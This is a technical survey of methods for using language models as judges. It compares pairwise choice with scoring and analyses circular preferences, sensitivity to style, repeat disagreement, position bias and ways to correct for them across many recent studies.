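Many benchmarks compare every model with one fixed baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge 20 models, using each in turn as the baseline. Only 20% of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley-Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers, from 0.950 to 0.964. The improvement is small and requires much more judging, but the ranking no longer depends on the choice of baseline.

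### Circular preferences

Suppose A beats B 10–5, B beats C 10–5 and C beats A 10–5. Each response wins 15 of its 30 comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength. This looks like a three-way tie and doesn't show that the preferences are circular.

It is easy to check for circles before fitting anything. If the judge gives one verdict per pair and no ties, and response $i$ wins $w_i$ comparisons, the number of circular triads is

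$$T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{w_i}{2}$$

The first term counts all groups of three. The sum counts the groups without a circle, since each of these has exactly one response that beats the other two. With four responses and wins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, there are 4 − (3 + 1) = 0 circles. With wins of 2, 2, 1 and 1, there are 4 − (1 + 1) = 2, the most possible with four responses. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use this count in *Can LLMs Rank?* to calculate the coefficient of consistency, $1 - T/T_{max}$, which is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second.

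A judge with no circles can still be unstable, because it might follow one random order for a whole run and a different one in the next. Pokharel and colleagues had three models decide which of two homeless households, or two emergency patients, should get help first. Llama's choices contained the fewest circles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

Circular preferences used to be fairly common. In the study by Xu, Ruis and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' answers were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of questions, most often when the models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo was inconsistent on 21% to 23%, regardless of which models it compared. But when the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all questions, they found no circular preferences among the models.

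Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six newer judges, including GPT-5.4-mini, on school texts and student essays. They showed each pair in both orders and treated a changed verdict as a tie. None of the judges produced a measurable share of strict circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. This is partly due to the method, since a circle now needs three clear verdicts that all stay the same when the order is swapped. The remaining inconsistencies were mostly broken chains of ties, where A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. These made up 4% to 29% of all groups of three. They needn't be mistakes, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

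Wang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation first made pairwise verdicts more accurate but also more circular, so less circular verdicts aren't always better.

In the Bradley-Terry model, if two responses differ in strength by $\Delta$, reversing one verdict between them changes the log-likelihood by $|\Delta|$. A reversed verdict between near-equals is therefore weak evidence of a bad judge, and Brocai and Becker argue that it does little damage to the ranking. This holds for a set of essays that range from poor to excellent but, as they acknowledge, much less for a leaderboard where the top five models are nearly equal.

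### An irrelevant change of style

Tripathi and colleagues asked which protocol is easier to fool. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which one each judge preferred. Then they had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the losing answer in one of three styles: assertive, wordy and academic, or flattering. They instructed it to leave the facts alone, including any errors. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer.

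They ran a second test on prompts that each set three formatting rules a program could check, such as using exactly three paragraphs. Both responses in a pair followed all three rules and differed only in style. The judge's prompt told it to assess only the formatting, so the right verdict was a tie, which the pairwise prompt offered as an option.

| Judge | Scores: flips | Choices: flips | Scores: ties on equal pairs | Choices: ties on equal pairs |
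|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

On average, changing the style flipped about 35% of the pairwise choices and 9% of the score-based preferences. The three styles had almost the same effect, and the large judges were no less susceptible than the small ones.

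Tripathi and colleagues also made the three lowest-ranked models on MT-Bench sound more assertive. These models rose sharply in the pairwise ranking but moved less in the score-based ranking. The researchers conclude that scoring is more robust and recommend it for tasks such as following instructions.

### Robust or just coarse

A judge that gives every response the same score never changes its verdict, so before we call scoring robust, we need to know how much of its stability comes from failing to distinguish between better and worse responses.

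Suppose a judge would rate two answers 5.3 and 5.0 on a fine enough scale, and an assertive style adds 0.4 points to the weaker one. In a direct comparison, the weaker answer now wins, 5.4 to 5.3. With whole-number scores, both answers get a 5 with or without the change in style. But a 0.4-point improvement in the weaker answer's content would also leave the scores unchanged.

Tripathi and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which should almost never be equal. Since 85% to 93% of them tied, the researchers presumably rounded them. In that case, an answer that lost 5 to 6 would have to rise by two points to count as a flip, while even the slightest change could flip a pairwise choice.

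Some of the flips on MT-Bench may also have been reasonable. The losing answers often came from weak models, and o3-mini, a stronger model, rewrote them. Clearer or more confident writing can improve an answer's general quality. The study has no control in which o3-mini rewrote an answer without adding one of the three styles.

The best evidence that scoring is more robust comes from another part of the study, where one response followed all the formatting rules and the other broke one, two or three. With the original style, both pairwise choice and scoring usually favored the right response. When the worse response was made assertive, pairwise choice became much less accurate, especially if that response broke only one or two rules, while scoring stayed about as accurate. Coarse scores can't explain this, because a judge that missed the difference wouldn't rank the responses correctly. So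 scoring really was more robust for a criterion that the judge could check, when the violations were big enough to lower the score by a point.

The ranking by scores was stable but not necessarily better. It placed GPT-4 among the bottom three of the six models on MT-Bench, although GPT-4 was widely considered the strongest of them at the time.

Landesberg found that a judge can often tell apart responses that it scores the same. GPT-5 scored responses from 0 to 100, and in a separate prompt chose between them. It used only about 20 of the possible scores. On 7,000 pairs, the scores tied 59.8% of the time, and the direct choices tied 3.9% of the time. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied but the reference ratings favoured one response, and GPT-5's direct choice picked that response 78.5% of the time.

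Other studies found the same loss of detail in scores. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), researchers added silence to speech recordings, a change that was irrelevant or nearly so. The judge gave identical scores 84% to 86% of the time, but when it had to choose, it picked the padded version only about 7% of the time. This judge would have looked robust in a test based on scores. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) steered models to put more emphasis on certain values. Win rates in direct comparisons were 55% to 65%, while steering strength explained less than 3% of the variation in scores from 0 to 10.

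Pairwise selection also seems better at separating whole models. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, splits the variation in verdicts into parts. One part, $\sigma_s^2$, comes from differences between the models under test, and another, $\sigma_{sj}^2$, comes from judges disagreeing about which models are better. With one judge, no number of questions can raise the reliability above

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

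This ceiling was 0.986 for choices, provided the judge saw each pair in both orders. For scores on a generic 0–5 rubric, it was between 0.798 and 0.929 with six current judges, depending on the questions. Anand stresses a bigger gap, but that gap relies on lower scoring figures from a panel that included a deliberately weak judge. The pairwise test also covered only 11 models and 19 questions. A better scoring prompt closes some of the gap. On MT-Bench questions, switching from the generic rubric to the benchmark's own prompt, which has a 1–10 scale and reference answers, raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798 for a panel of eight judges.

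Even so, scoring can be better than pairwise comparison at finding the best response. When Landesberg had GPT-4.1-mini pick the best of four responses to 100 prompts, scoring achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while comparing all pairs achieved 12.3%. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons. These samples are small, but the results suggest that more decisive verdicts don't necessarily lead to better decisions.

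### The Comparative Trap and PRePair

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, measured accuracy instead of flips, using two sets of answer pairs with human preferences. MT-Bench contains ordinary answers. LLMBar-Adversarial contains 319 pairs in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks better but does not follow it. One instruction, for instance, asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better response describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the other lists nine applications without choosing one.

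They also proposed a hybrid called PRePair:

1. The judge writes an assessment of the first response without seeing the second.
2. It does the same for the second response.
3. It sees both responses with both assessments and chooses.

The table shows how often each method agreed with the human preference.

| Judge | LLMBar: scores | LLMBar: choices | LLMBar: PRePair | MT-Bench: scores | MT-Bench: choices | MT-Bench: PRePair |
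|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 54.2% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 78.1% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 80.9% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

Scoring was better on the misleading pairs, while choosing was better on the ordinary ones. Scoring's advantage on LLMBar can't come from ties, because a tie doesn't count as correct here. This result supports Tripathi and colleagues' conclusion more strongly than their own flip rates do.

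The advantage shrinks as judges improve, from 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points (about six of the 319 pairs) for GPT-4o. These models are old now, and the trap may be much smaller for current ones.

Ties probably account for part of the gap on MT-Bench, where the judges gave whole-number scores and a tie counts as wrong whenever people picked a winner. But on a separate set of 358 ordinary pairs, Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores, which rarely tie, and choosing was still 4 to 12 points more accurate than scoring.

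PRePair recovers much of the accuracy that ordinary pairwise choice loses on LLMBar, especially for weaker judges. But it does no better than match simple scoring with GPT-4o-mini, and it falls slightly short with GPT-4 and GPT-4o. On MT-Bench it is no better than ordinary pairwise choice, and for two judges it is 2 to 3 points worse. Its main advantage is that it does reasonably well on both sets, which is useful when the evaluator doesn't know which kind of pair to expect.

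Writing the assessments separately seems to help GPT-3.5 Turbo. It scored 54.2% on LLMBar with PRePair, which keeps them separate, but only 37.6% when a single prompt showed it both responses and asked for the same two assessments. GPT-4o did equally well either way.

The researchers also read the explanations behind 100 wrong choices on LLMBar. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but chose it anyway. A judge can evidently identify a flaw without giving it enough weight, and a rubric that ties the flaw to a particular score may help with the weighting.

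### Fifty repeats of the same comparison

A judge choosing between two nearly equal answers may not choose the same one next time. Yagubyan (2026) measured this in *The Coin Flip Judge?* with 29 tasks in ten categories, such as coding, writing and ethics. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each answered every task. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, then compared each pair of answers 50 times at temperature 1 and scored each answer 50 times from 1 to 10.

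Yagubyan measures disagreement as the share of repeats that differ from the most common verdict:

$$FR = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{tie})}{N}$$

If a judge picks A 40 times, B 7 times and a tie 3 times, the rate is 1 − 40/50 = 20%. The average over both judges was 13.6%. A few tasks caused most of the disagreement. The median task had a rate of 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but 8 of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each judge, and the highest rate was 56%. At temperature zero, the averages fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

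The 13.6% may include disagreement caused by answer order, because the paper states that the order varied at random between repeats. That also casts doubt on its finding that GPT-4o-mini favours the first answer, which rests on "A" winning most repeats on 21 of 29 tasks. If the order varied, "A" must refer to a particular answer rather than a position, since a judge that always preferred the same answer would otherwise pick "A" only half the time. The result could then mean that GPT-4o-mini preferred its own answers.

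The judges kept picking winners even though the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan concludes that making a judge choose can produce certainty about differences that don't exist.

At least some of the differences between the answers were probably real, though small. Single scores had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so an average of 50 scores is fairly precise. If the answers had been equal, chance alone would have produced an average gap of about 0.1, and the observed gaps are two to four times that. The significance test doesn't settle the question, because it measures whether one model's answers scored higher across all tasks. If each model was better on half of them, the test would find no difference. On 8 to 10 of the tasks, a judge also gave the same verdict all 50 times. Verdicts that consistent aren't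 random, although the judge may be reacting to something trivial.

The study shows that a clear winner can be only slightly better than the other answer. It also shows that single scores wouldn't have helped much, because a score with a standard deviation of 0.6 has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, several times the gap between the answers.

A single comparison matched the majority of the 50 repeats 86.6% of the time. Three repeats raised this to about 90%, and 11 raised it to 95%. On the 15 tasks with the most disagreement, reaching 90% took 15 repeats, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. A stable majority can still be wrong, and Yagubyan had no human verdicts to check it against. The two judges' majorities agreed on only 22 of the 29 tasks, for a kappa of 0.51.

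These numbers shouldn't be applied to judging in general. The sample is small, both judges come from one provider, and the answers were deliberately close, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. Pairs with an obvious winner would need far fewer repeats.

### Matching the protocol to the question

Scoring is the right protocol when the result has to be an absolute level of quality or safety. Knowing which of two replies is better doesn't establish whether a chatbot's replies are safe enough to release, or whether this month's model is better than a fixed standard. Scoring also suits criteria that a judge can check one response at a time, such as whether a reply follows its instructions, and situations where there is an incentive to win on style, as there is when a model is trained on a judge's choices.

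Pairwise choice suits questions about small differences between acceptable responses, such as which of two similar models writes better summaries. The judge needs to see each pair in both orders, and the comparison needs enough questions. Anand estimates that with one judge and 30 questions, a difference in win rate has to be about 19 percentage points to be distinguishable from noise, and about 10 points with 500 questions. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons was 7 points. Win rates should be reported with average scores, because a 60% win rate might reflect a large improvement on some questions or a barely visible one on most of them.

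To pick the best of many responses, it probably makes sense to score them all and then run pairwise comparisons on any that tie for first place. Scoring 20 responses takes 20 calls, and if three tie, comparing those three in both orders takes six more. Comparing all 20 in both orders would take 380. Landesberg's results on tied pairs suggest that the extra comparisons would often find the better response, but none of these studies tested the combination. The pairwise step would also still be vulnerable to an assertive tone, which has the most influence when the responses are close in quality.

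## Position bias: when the order of the answers decides

When a judge compares two responses, position bias can make the verdict depend on which one it reads first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, with ChatGPT as the judge. By changing only the order of the answers, they could make Vicuna-13B, a small open model, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most of the judges they tested favoured the first answer. Some later judges favour the first answer and others the second.

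A judge has position bias if a response's chance of winning, measured over many runs, depends on its place in the prompt. A single order flip, where the judge picks a different response after the two are swapped, doesn't prove this. A judge that chose at random would flip on half of all pairs, and it would contradict itself just as often on identical prompts, which is repeat disagreement.

### The arithmetic of a swap

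The logit scale makes the effect easy to calculate. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even chance. Let $d$ be A's advantage over B and $b$ the advantage of standing first. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{A wins})}{P(\text{B wins})} = \begin{cases} d + b & \text{if A stands first} \\ d - b & \text{if A stands second} \end{cases}$$

Suppose $d$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1. Without position bias, A would win 62% of the time. With it, A wins 82% of the time when first (a logit of 1.5) and 38% when second (a logit of −0.5). If the judge sees the pair once in each order, and the two verdicts are independent draws, there are four possible results:

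| Result over both orders | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A wins twice | 0.82 × 0.38 | 31% |
| B wins twice | 0.18 × 0.62 | 11% |
| The first answer wins twice | 0.82 × 0.62 | 51% |
| The second answer wins twice | 0.18 × 0.38 | 7% |

The last two rows are order flips, which total 58%. Position bias causes only some of them. If the judge had seen an identical prompt twice, it would have contradicted itself 30% of the time with A first and 47% with A second, or 38% on average. Swapping the order adds just under 20 points.

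At temperature zero, the judge in this model always gives the same verdict on an identical prompt. On this pair it picks whichever answer comes first, so swapping the order always flips the verdict. In general, the verdict flips whenever $b$ is larger than the gap between the answers, which happens most often on close pairs.

### Three measures

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) set out three measures in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, which shares its main title with the paper by Thakur and colleagues.

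Repetition stability shows how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it receives the same prompt again:

$$RS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\max_k |C_k^j|}{n_j}$$

Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $n_j$ is the number of times the judge was given prompt $j$, and $|C_k^j|$ is the number of times it chose option $k$ for that prompt. Repetition stability is 1 minus the average disagreement rate that Yagubyan used. The judge in the example gives its most common verdict 82% of the time in one order and 62% in the other, so its repetition stability over many repeats is 0.72.

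Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge prefers the same response in both orders. In the example it is 31% + 11%, or 42%.

Preference fairness gives the direction of the bias. Let $p$ be the share of all pairs on which the first answer wins twice, and $r$ the share on which the second does. The measure weights each of these by its share of the inconsistent pairs:

$$PF_{raw} = r \cdot \frac{r}{r+p} - p \cdot \frac{p}{r+p}$$

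Shi and colleagues then rescale the result to run from −1 (the first answer always wins) to 1 (the second always wins). Their formula simplifies to $(r^2 - p^2)/(r + p) = r - p$. In the example, that is 0.07 − 0.51 = −0.44, a strong preference for the first answer.

A judge can have a perfect fairness of 0 even when the order of the answers changes many of its verdicts. If it picks whichever answer comes first on 20% of pairs and whichever comes second on another 20%, the two preferences cancel out, but the order still changes the verdict on 40% of pairs.

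### Close answers

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, with over 150,000 evaluations. The answers came from about 40 models and covered 22 tasks from MT-Bench and DevBench, a software development benchmark. The judges compared each answer with one from a fixed baseline, in both orders. The baseline was Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human on DevBench.

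They ran every judge at temperature 1 and repeated a sample of the prompts three times. The capable judges' verdicts were consistent enough across repeats that chance could not explain why they flipped when the answers swapped places. The size of the bias varied a lot between judges and between tasks, and the same judge could favour the first answer on one task and the second on another. Prompt length made little difference. The quality gap between the two answers mattered most, and judges were much less consistent when the answers were about equally good.

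There is a catch in how they measured the gap. They had no independent ratings, so they took the judge's own verdicts and counted each flip as half a win for either side. If a model wins $W$ of its $n$ comparisons in both orders, ties $T$ and has $F$ flips, the gap is

$$\delta = \left|\frac{W + \tfrac{1}{2}(T + F)}{n} - \frac{1}{2}\right|$$

More flips move the fraction closer to one half, regardless of the quality of the answers. A model whose comparisons flip 80% of the time can't have a gap above 0.1. Some of the link between small gaps and flips therefore comes from the formula itself.

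The conclusion is probably still right, because the arithmetic predicts it and Feng and colleagues found much higher mismatch rates on their hard pairs.

Shi and colleagues also found more position bias on the pairs where their judges disagreed. A team with several judges could use such disagreement to choose which pairs to review.

### What swapping repairs and what it costs

The standard remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders. The two common ways to combine the verdicts give different numbers.

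Averaging gives each answer the benefit of first place once. In the example, A's average is (82% + 38%) / 2, or 60%. Two equally good answers would get exactly 50% each, however strong the bias. But 60% is slightly below the 62% an unbiased judge would have given A, and a stronger bias shrinks A's lead further. If first place added 3 instead of 1, A would win 97% of the time when first and 8% when second, for an average of 52%, and it would take many more comparisons to detect that A is better.

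The other way is to count only the verdicts that agree in both orders and call everything else a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did. In the example, 58% of the comparisons become ties, and A wins 31 of the remaining 42 percentage points, or 73%. The ratio of A's double wins to B's is $e^{2d}$, which doesn't contain $b$, so the bias cancels. With a first-place advantage of 3, there would be 90% ties, but A would still win 73% of the rest. This method discards data and exaggerates A's margin, because 73% is well above the true 62%.

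These ties can also include cases where the judge declared a tie and cases where it picked a different winner when the order was swapped. Reporting the two separately is more useful, since the second kind shows how much the order mattered.

Swapping doubles the number of judge calls, and comparing three or more answers takes even more. Shi and colleagues used as many orders as there were answers, so that each answer appeared in each position once.

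Showing each pair once, in random order, takes fewer judge calls than showing it in both orders. Over a large set, this evens out the advantage of position, which is enough for estimating a win rate. It does not reduce the effect of order on the verdict for any single pair.

Keeping the answers in a fixed order can ruin a test. According to Norman and colleagues, the standard way of loading RewardBench for judges that write their verdicts puts every preferred response first. A judge that always answered "A" would be right every time, and Cohen's kappa is zero for every judge because the correct label never varies. After randomising the order, Norman and colleagues found kappas from 0.62 to 0.90.

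Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for features that move with a response, such as an assertive tone or a misleading author label, because they have the same influence in both positions. It also doesn't make a weak judge accurate.

### Position bias in 2026

Norman and colleagues published the broadest recent survey in June 2026, covering 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. They measure position bias as the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50%. The table shows eight of the judges, with repeatability on a scale where 1 is perfect.

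| Judge | Repeatability, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Order flips, MT-Bench | Order flips, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.947 | 0.037 | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.959 | 0.047 | 12.7% | 38.0% |
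| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, and also the most biased. They call this the consistency-bias paradox, although it is expected from the arithmetic at temperature zero. Only two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined a repeatability above 0.95 with a position bias above 0.10. Claude Opus 4.6 was both repeatable and nearly unbiased.

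MiniMax M2.7 flips almost as often as Qwen on MT-Bench, but its position bias is close to zero and its repeatability is low. Its flips must therefore go in both directions, and many are probably verdicts that would also vary if the same prompt were repeated without a swap. Norman and colleagues advise checking that a highly repeatable judge has a position bias below 0.10. MiniMax would be well within that limit even though swapping the answers changes 18% of its verdicts, so it makes sense to check the flip rate too.

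The exact sizes of the bias figures are hard to interpret. If a judge never declares a tie, the first answer's win rate can differ from 50% by at most half the flip rate. For Qwen that limit would be about 0.095, but the published bias figure is 0.192. Ties may explain the discrepancy, since MT-Bench allows them. The flip rates are easier to interpret.

The median flip rate rose from 9% to 17% on JudgeBench, where the questions are harder, though the two strongest judges flipped slightly less. Newer judges were not always less biased, as GPT-5.4 had more position bias than GPT-4o. Bias also differed between models in the same family: Gemini 2.5 Pro had a position bias of 0.002, far below Gemini 2.5 Flash. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited built-in reasoning where they could, so judges that reason at length could behave differently.

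The gap between raw agreement and kappa was 34 to 41 points on MT-Bench but only 6 to 21 points on RewardBench. RewardBench has no ties, which fits the earlier suspicion that ties cause much of the gap on MT-Bench.

A second 2026 study shows how much one judge's bias can change between tests. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) paired the news summaries from SummEval and showed each pair to three judges in both orders at temperature zero. They estimated a bias $\beta$ for each judge. In their formula, being shown first adds $2\beta$ to the logit, so a negative $\beta$ means the judge prefers the summary shown second.

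| Judge | Estimated β | First-place effect (2β) | First summary wins twice | Second summary wins twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | −0.22 | 38 pairs | 68 pairs |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −1.14 | 27 pairs | 273 pairs |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | −4.70 | 1 pair | 794 pairs |

The set apparently had 1,000 pairs, so Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever summary came second on about four fifths of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably has a slight bias toward the second summary, since a split of 68 to 38 would rarely happen by chance. Zhang and colleagues describe it as effectively free of position bias, which is close to the truth.

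In the survey by Norman and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on only 12% of MT-Bench pairs and had a position bias of 0.041. The SummEval result would have been hard to predict from those numbers. The summaries may have been closer in quality than the MT-Bench answers, since each pair covers the same article, and the prompts also differed. GPT-4o-mini's bias may even change direction between benchmarks, if Yagubyan's doubtful first-place result is right. Position bias on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to position bias on another, and a team should measure it with its own prompt and kind of material.

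### Tests with identical answers

One test for position bias is to show the judge the same answer twice. The only correct verdict is a tie, so any preference is an error, and the test needs no human labels. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls this error "dark current", after the small current that a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

They gave three open judges 40 comparisons of identical answers, and all three declared a tie every time. They then used 60 pairs of answers that differed in wording but met the same requirements on a checklist, and showed each pair in both orders:

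| Judge | Same answer wins twice | Same place wins twice | Tie in one order only | Tie in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 27 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0 | 5 | 21 | 34 |

Llama passed the identical-answer test perfectly, but the order of the answers decided its verdict in 58 of 60 close pairs. This is probably because a judge can recognise that two texts are identical without assessing their quality. When the wording differs, the judge has to compare the answers, and if it tends to avoid ties, even a weak preference for one position decides the verdict.

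The same experiment shows that position bias fades as the difference in quality between the answers grows. Usami and colleagues also made pairs in which one answer met between one and five more requirements than the other. With a difference of one, Llama picked the better answer 61% of the time, not far above the 50% a judge would get by always picking the same position. With a difference of five, it was right every time. The researchers set the quality gap themselves, so this evidence isn't circular like the measure Shi and colleagues used.

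Blank answers need to be counted separately from ordinary duplicates. Llama picked a winner in all 80 comparisons of two empty answers or two strings of spaces, but in none of the 40 comparisons of ordinary duplicates. Pooling the two groups would give a failure rate of two thirds, even though Llama failed only on input that most systems would reject.

A judge can also pass this test by declaring ties too readily, so a second test should check whether it can still find the better answer. In their main experiment, Usami and colleagues used 102 items from RewardBench 2. Qwen2.5 32B never preferred one of two identical answers, with either a neutral prompt or a stricter one. But on pairs with a known better answer, the stricter prompt lowered its success from 82% to 59%, mostly because its ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204 verdicts. With that prompt, it was right 72% of the time in one order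 and 46% in the other, even though it had passed the test with identical answers.

Order doesn't always affect verdicts on close pairs. Usami and colleagues also built 96 pairs of short programs that were written differently but gave the same output for every allowed input. Three newer judges, including gpt-oss-120b, declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders. The prompt told them to judge only correctness, which they could work out, and not style or length. Order seems to matter less when the judge has a definite way to check that two answers are equal.

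### Verdicts read from the first token

The way a program reads the verdict can itself create position bias. Usually the program searches the judge's written output for the verdict. Looking only at the first token and comparing the probabilities of "A" and "B" takes less compute. Some software does the equivalent by blocking every token except those two, which guarantees a valid verdict.

The judge may not have been about to give a verdict. If it would have begun with "Let's compare the two solutions", then "A" and "B" have only the probability left over from that opening, and the larger share needn't reflect any assessment. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* with five open judges, using a prompt that told each one to answer with exactly one character. They read the verdict from the first token, then let the judge write freely and read the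 verdict from the text.

For 924 pairs, the judge would not have started its output with a verdict in either order. When the verdict was read from a forced first token, it flipped on 89.7% of these pairs after the answers swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the judge wrote its output first. In 827 of the 829 forced-token flips, the verdict favored whichever answer came first.

The 47.5% isn't a good result either, because these prompts allowed no ties and a judge guessing at random would flip on half the pairs. Accuracy on these pairs was near chance with both methods, but the judges chose either position when they wrote freely, while the forced reading nearly always returned the first answer. This also explains why the method changed overall accuracy by less than a point in seven of ten test conditions. A team that checks only accuracy wouldn't notice the problem, and one that measures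 position bias with the forced reading would overestimate it.

Small details, such as how the answers are labeled, affect how often a judge gives its verdict first. Qwen3 8B did so on 51% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers were labeled X and Y, and on 68% when they were labeled 1 and 2. On LLMBar, where the comparisons are shorter, it did so every time. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini nearly always gave their verdict first, so all 924 pairs came from Qwen3 judges. The largest judge had 8 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with large commercial models, many of which don't provide the probabilities.

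Even when a judge gave its verdict first, it then reasoned its way to the other answer on up to 5.5% of those pairs.

Villuri and colleagues suggest taking the judge's first token as the verdict when it is one, and letting the judge write a longer response only when it isn't. This avoided 85% of the writing in their tests. The probability-weighted verdicts described earlier need the same check, because they also depend on the judge answering immediately.

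Asking for an explanation can also make verdicts depend more on the order of the answers. Wang and colleagues, who studied those probabilities, compared pairwise verdicts in the two orders with and without an explanation. Leaving out the explanation always reduced the mean squared difference between the two orders, even when it increased the mean absolute difference. Squaring gives large differences more weight, so explanations seem to make the verdict swing from one extreme to the other more often.

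### Statistical correction

A program can also estimate the position bias and subtract it instead of averaging it away. For one pair and one judge, with the example's logits of 1.5 and −0.5, half the sum is A's advantage (0.5) and half the difference is the first-place effect (1). If the judge returns only a verdict, the logits aren't available, so the program has to estimate both quantities from many pairs.

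Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, do this by adding an order term to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = s_i - s_j + a\,b_k$$

Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the strengths that judge $k$ assigns to the two models under test, $b_k$ is that judge's first-place effect, and $a$ is 1 if model $i$'s answer comes first and −1 if it comes second.

Showing the judge each pair in both orders is the surest way to separate strength from order, but it isn't strictly necessary. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, always in that order, and the first answer wins 73% of the time in each comparison. This looks like a circular preference unless we add an order term $b$. Each comparison then has a logit of 1, which equals the difference in strength between the two models plus $b$. When we add the three logits, the strengths cancel and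 leave $3b = 3$, so $b$ is 1 and the three models are equally strong.

This relies on the model being right. If the judge really does have circular preferences, the program will misclassify them as position bias, so directly swapping the order of the answers gives better evidence.

Some designs can't separate position bias from answer quality. If a benchmark compares every model with one baseline and always puts the baseline second, a high win rate could mean that the models are good or that the judge favors whichever answer comes first. The win rates are therefore unreliable, but the models' ranking still holds because they all get the same advantage.

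Cai and colleagues also show why averaging both orders differs from removing the bias. Bradley-Terry assumes that logits add up from pair to pair, but the logits of averaged probabilities don't. The error is negligible when the first-place effect is 1 logit and the differences in strength are small. But if the effect is 3 logits, A leads B by 3 and B leads C by 3, the averaged win rate is 75% in both comparisons. Bradley-Terry then predicts that A beats C 90% of the time, while the actual average is 98%. Plain averaging is probably fine for most leaderboards with reasonably good judges.

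Correcting for position bias matters more when one answer order is much more common than the other. Cai and colleagues collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders, on questions from Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench and PandaLM. For five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, they then kept mostly one order, with only 5% of the comparisons swapped. A method that pooled the verdicts and ignored the order became much worse at predicting human preferences. The methods with an order term stayed stable, even after the researchers added eight artificial judges whose verdicts depended only on position.

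A judge can still disagree with people after the order effect is removed, so the second half of DIAL uses a limited number of human comparisons to adjust the judges' shared ranking. This helped most when human votes were scarce. On Chatbot Arena, with 20 models to rank, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to human votes alone needed about 800 votes before it worked in every trial, while DIAL produced good rankings with fewer.

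### Changing the judge

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) propose another correction, CalibraEval, which adjusts a judge's verdicts as the judge produces them and needs no human annotations. It is meant to reduce bias from both an answer's position and the label attached to it, such as "A" or "B".

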